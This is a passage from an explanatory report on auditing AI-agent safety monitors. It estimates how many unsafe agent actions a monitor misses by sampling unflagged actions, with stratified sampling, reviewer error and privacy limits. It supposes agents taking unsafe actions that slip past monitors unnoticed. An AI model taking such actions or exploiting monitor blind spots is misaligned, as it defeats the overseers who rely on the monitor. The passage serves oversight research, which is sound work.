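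AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems* points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing. This may be the most worrying gap for someone relying on a deployed monitor, because fewer alarms would look like good news even if the monitor had become less reliable.

### Auditing what the monitor did not flag

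The direct way to estimate how many unsafe actions a monitor misses is to have people review a random sample of the actions it didn't flag. If reviewers read *n* of *U* unflagged actions and find *k* unsafe ones, the estimated number of misses is *U* × *k* / *n*. Random selection gives subtle unsafe actions the same chance of being reviewed as obvious ones.

The difficulty is how rare the misses are. Suppose the 40 caught acts came from a service in which agents also took one million actions that the monitor didn't flag. A miss rate of 5% means that about 2 of these million actions were unsafe, and a miss rate of 60% means that 60 were. If reviewers read a fraction *f* of the actions and there are *M* misses, the chance that they find none is about (1 − *f*)^*M*. To rule out *M* misses with 95% confidence, they have to read enough to bring this chance down to 5% and then find nothing:

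| Misses to rule out | Miss rate if there were that many | Actions to read without finding any |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 49,000 |
| 40 | 50% | 72,000 |
| 10 | 20% | 259,000 |
| 3 | 7% | 632,000 |

At one minute per action, the reading in the first row would take about 800 hours, which a large company could easily manage. The last row would take over 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. An audit of manageable size can therefore expose a monitor that misses most unsafe acts, but confirming a miss rate of a few percent requires reading most of the record.

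These figures assume that reviewers recognise every unsafe act they read. If they recognise only half, ruling out 60 misses takes about 97,000 actions. Ruling out 3 misses becomes impossible, because reviewers who read all one million actions would still have a one-in-eight chance of overlooking all three. Human attention is also limited, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they oversee. A stronger language model could read far more, but it may overlook the same acts as the monitor, and then the audit would understate the misses for the same reason the employees' reports do.

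Sampling some kinds of action more heavily makes an audit much more efficient. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for their simulations, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The auditor divides the unflagged actions into groups, reads more from the riskier ones, and corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards:

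estimated misses = sum over groups of (actions in group × misses found / actions read)

Suppose 20,000 of the million unflagged actions delete files, publish code or use passwords, and these include 54 of the 60 misses. If reviewers read 10,000 actions drawn evenly from the whole million, they should expect 0.6 misses and will probably find none. If they read 5,000 from the risky group and 5,000 from the rest, they should expect to find 13 or 14 misses in the risky group. Each represents four misses in that group, so the estimate is about 54, with a standard error of 13. Less than 200 hours of reading would show the company that its monitor misses more than half of the unsafe acts.

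The audit would provide much less information about the other 980,000 actions. Reviewers would almost certainly find no misses among the 5,000 they read, but that result is consistent with up to about 590 misses in the whole group. So this method works well for kinds of action that the developer already considers risky, but leaves wide uncertainty about the rest. Reviewers can reduce that uncertainty only by reading more actions, and a company has to restart the audit whenever it retrains its agent, because the new agent may produce different misses.

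Privacy also limits what auditors can review. They can usually read everything a company's internal agents do, but the unflagged sessions of outside customers are mostly ordinary private work. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review system logs for reliability while protecting the people in them. A customer who has agreed to let a company investigate suspicious activity may not have agreed to let its staff read sessions chosen at random. A sample that includes only customers who consent may differ from the traffic the monitor handles.
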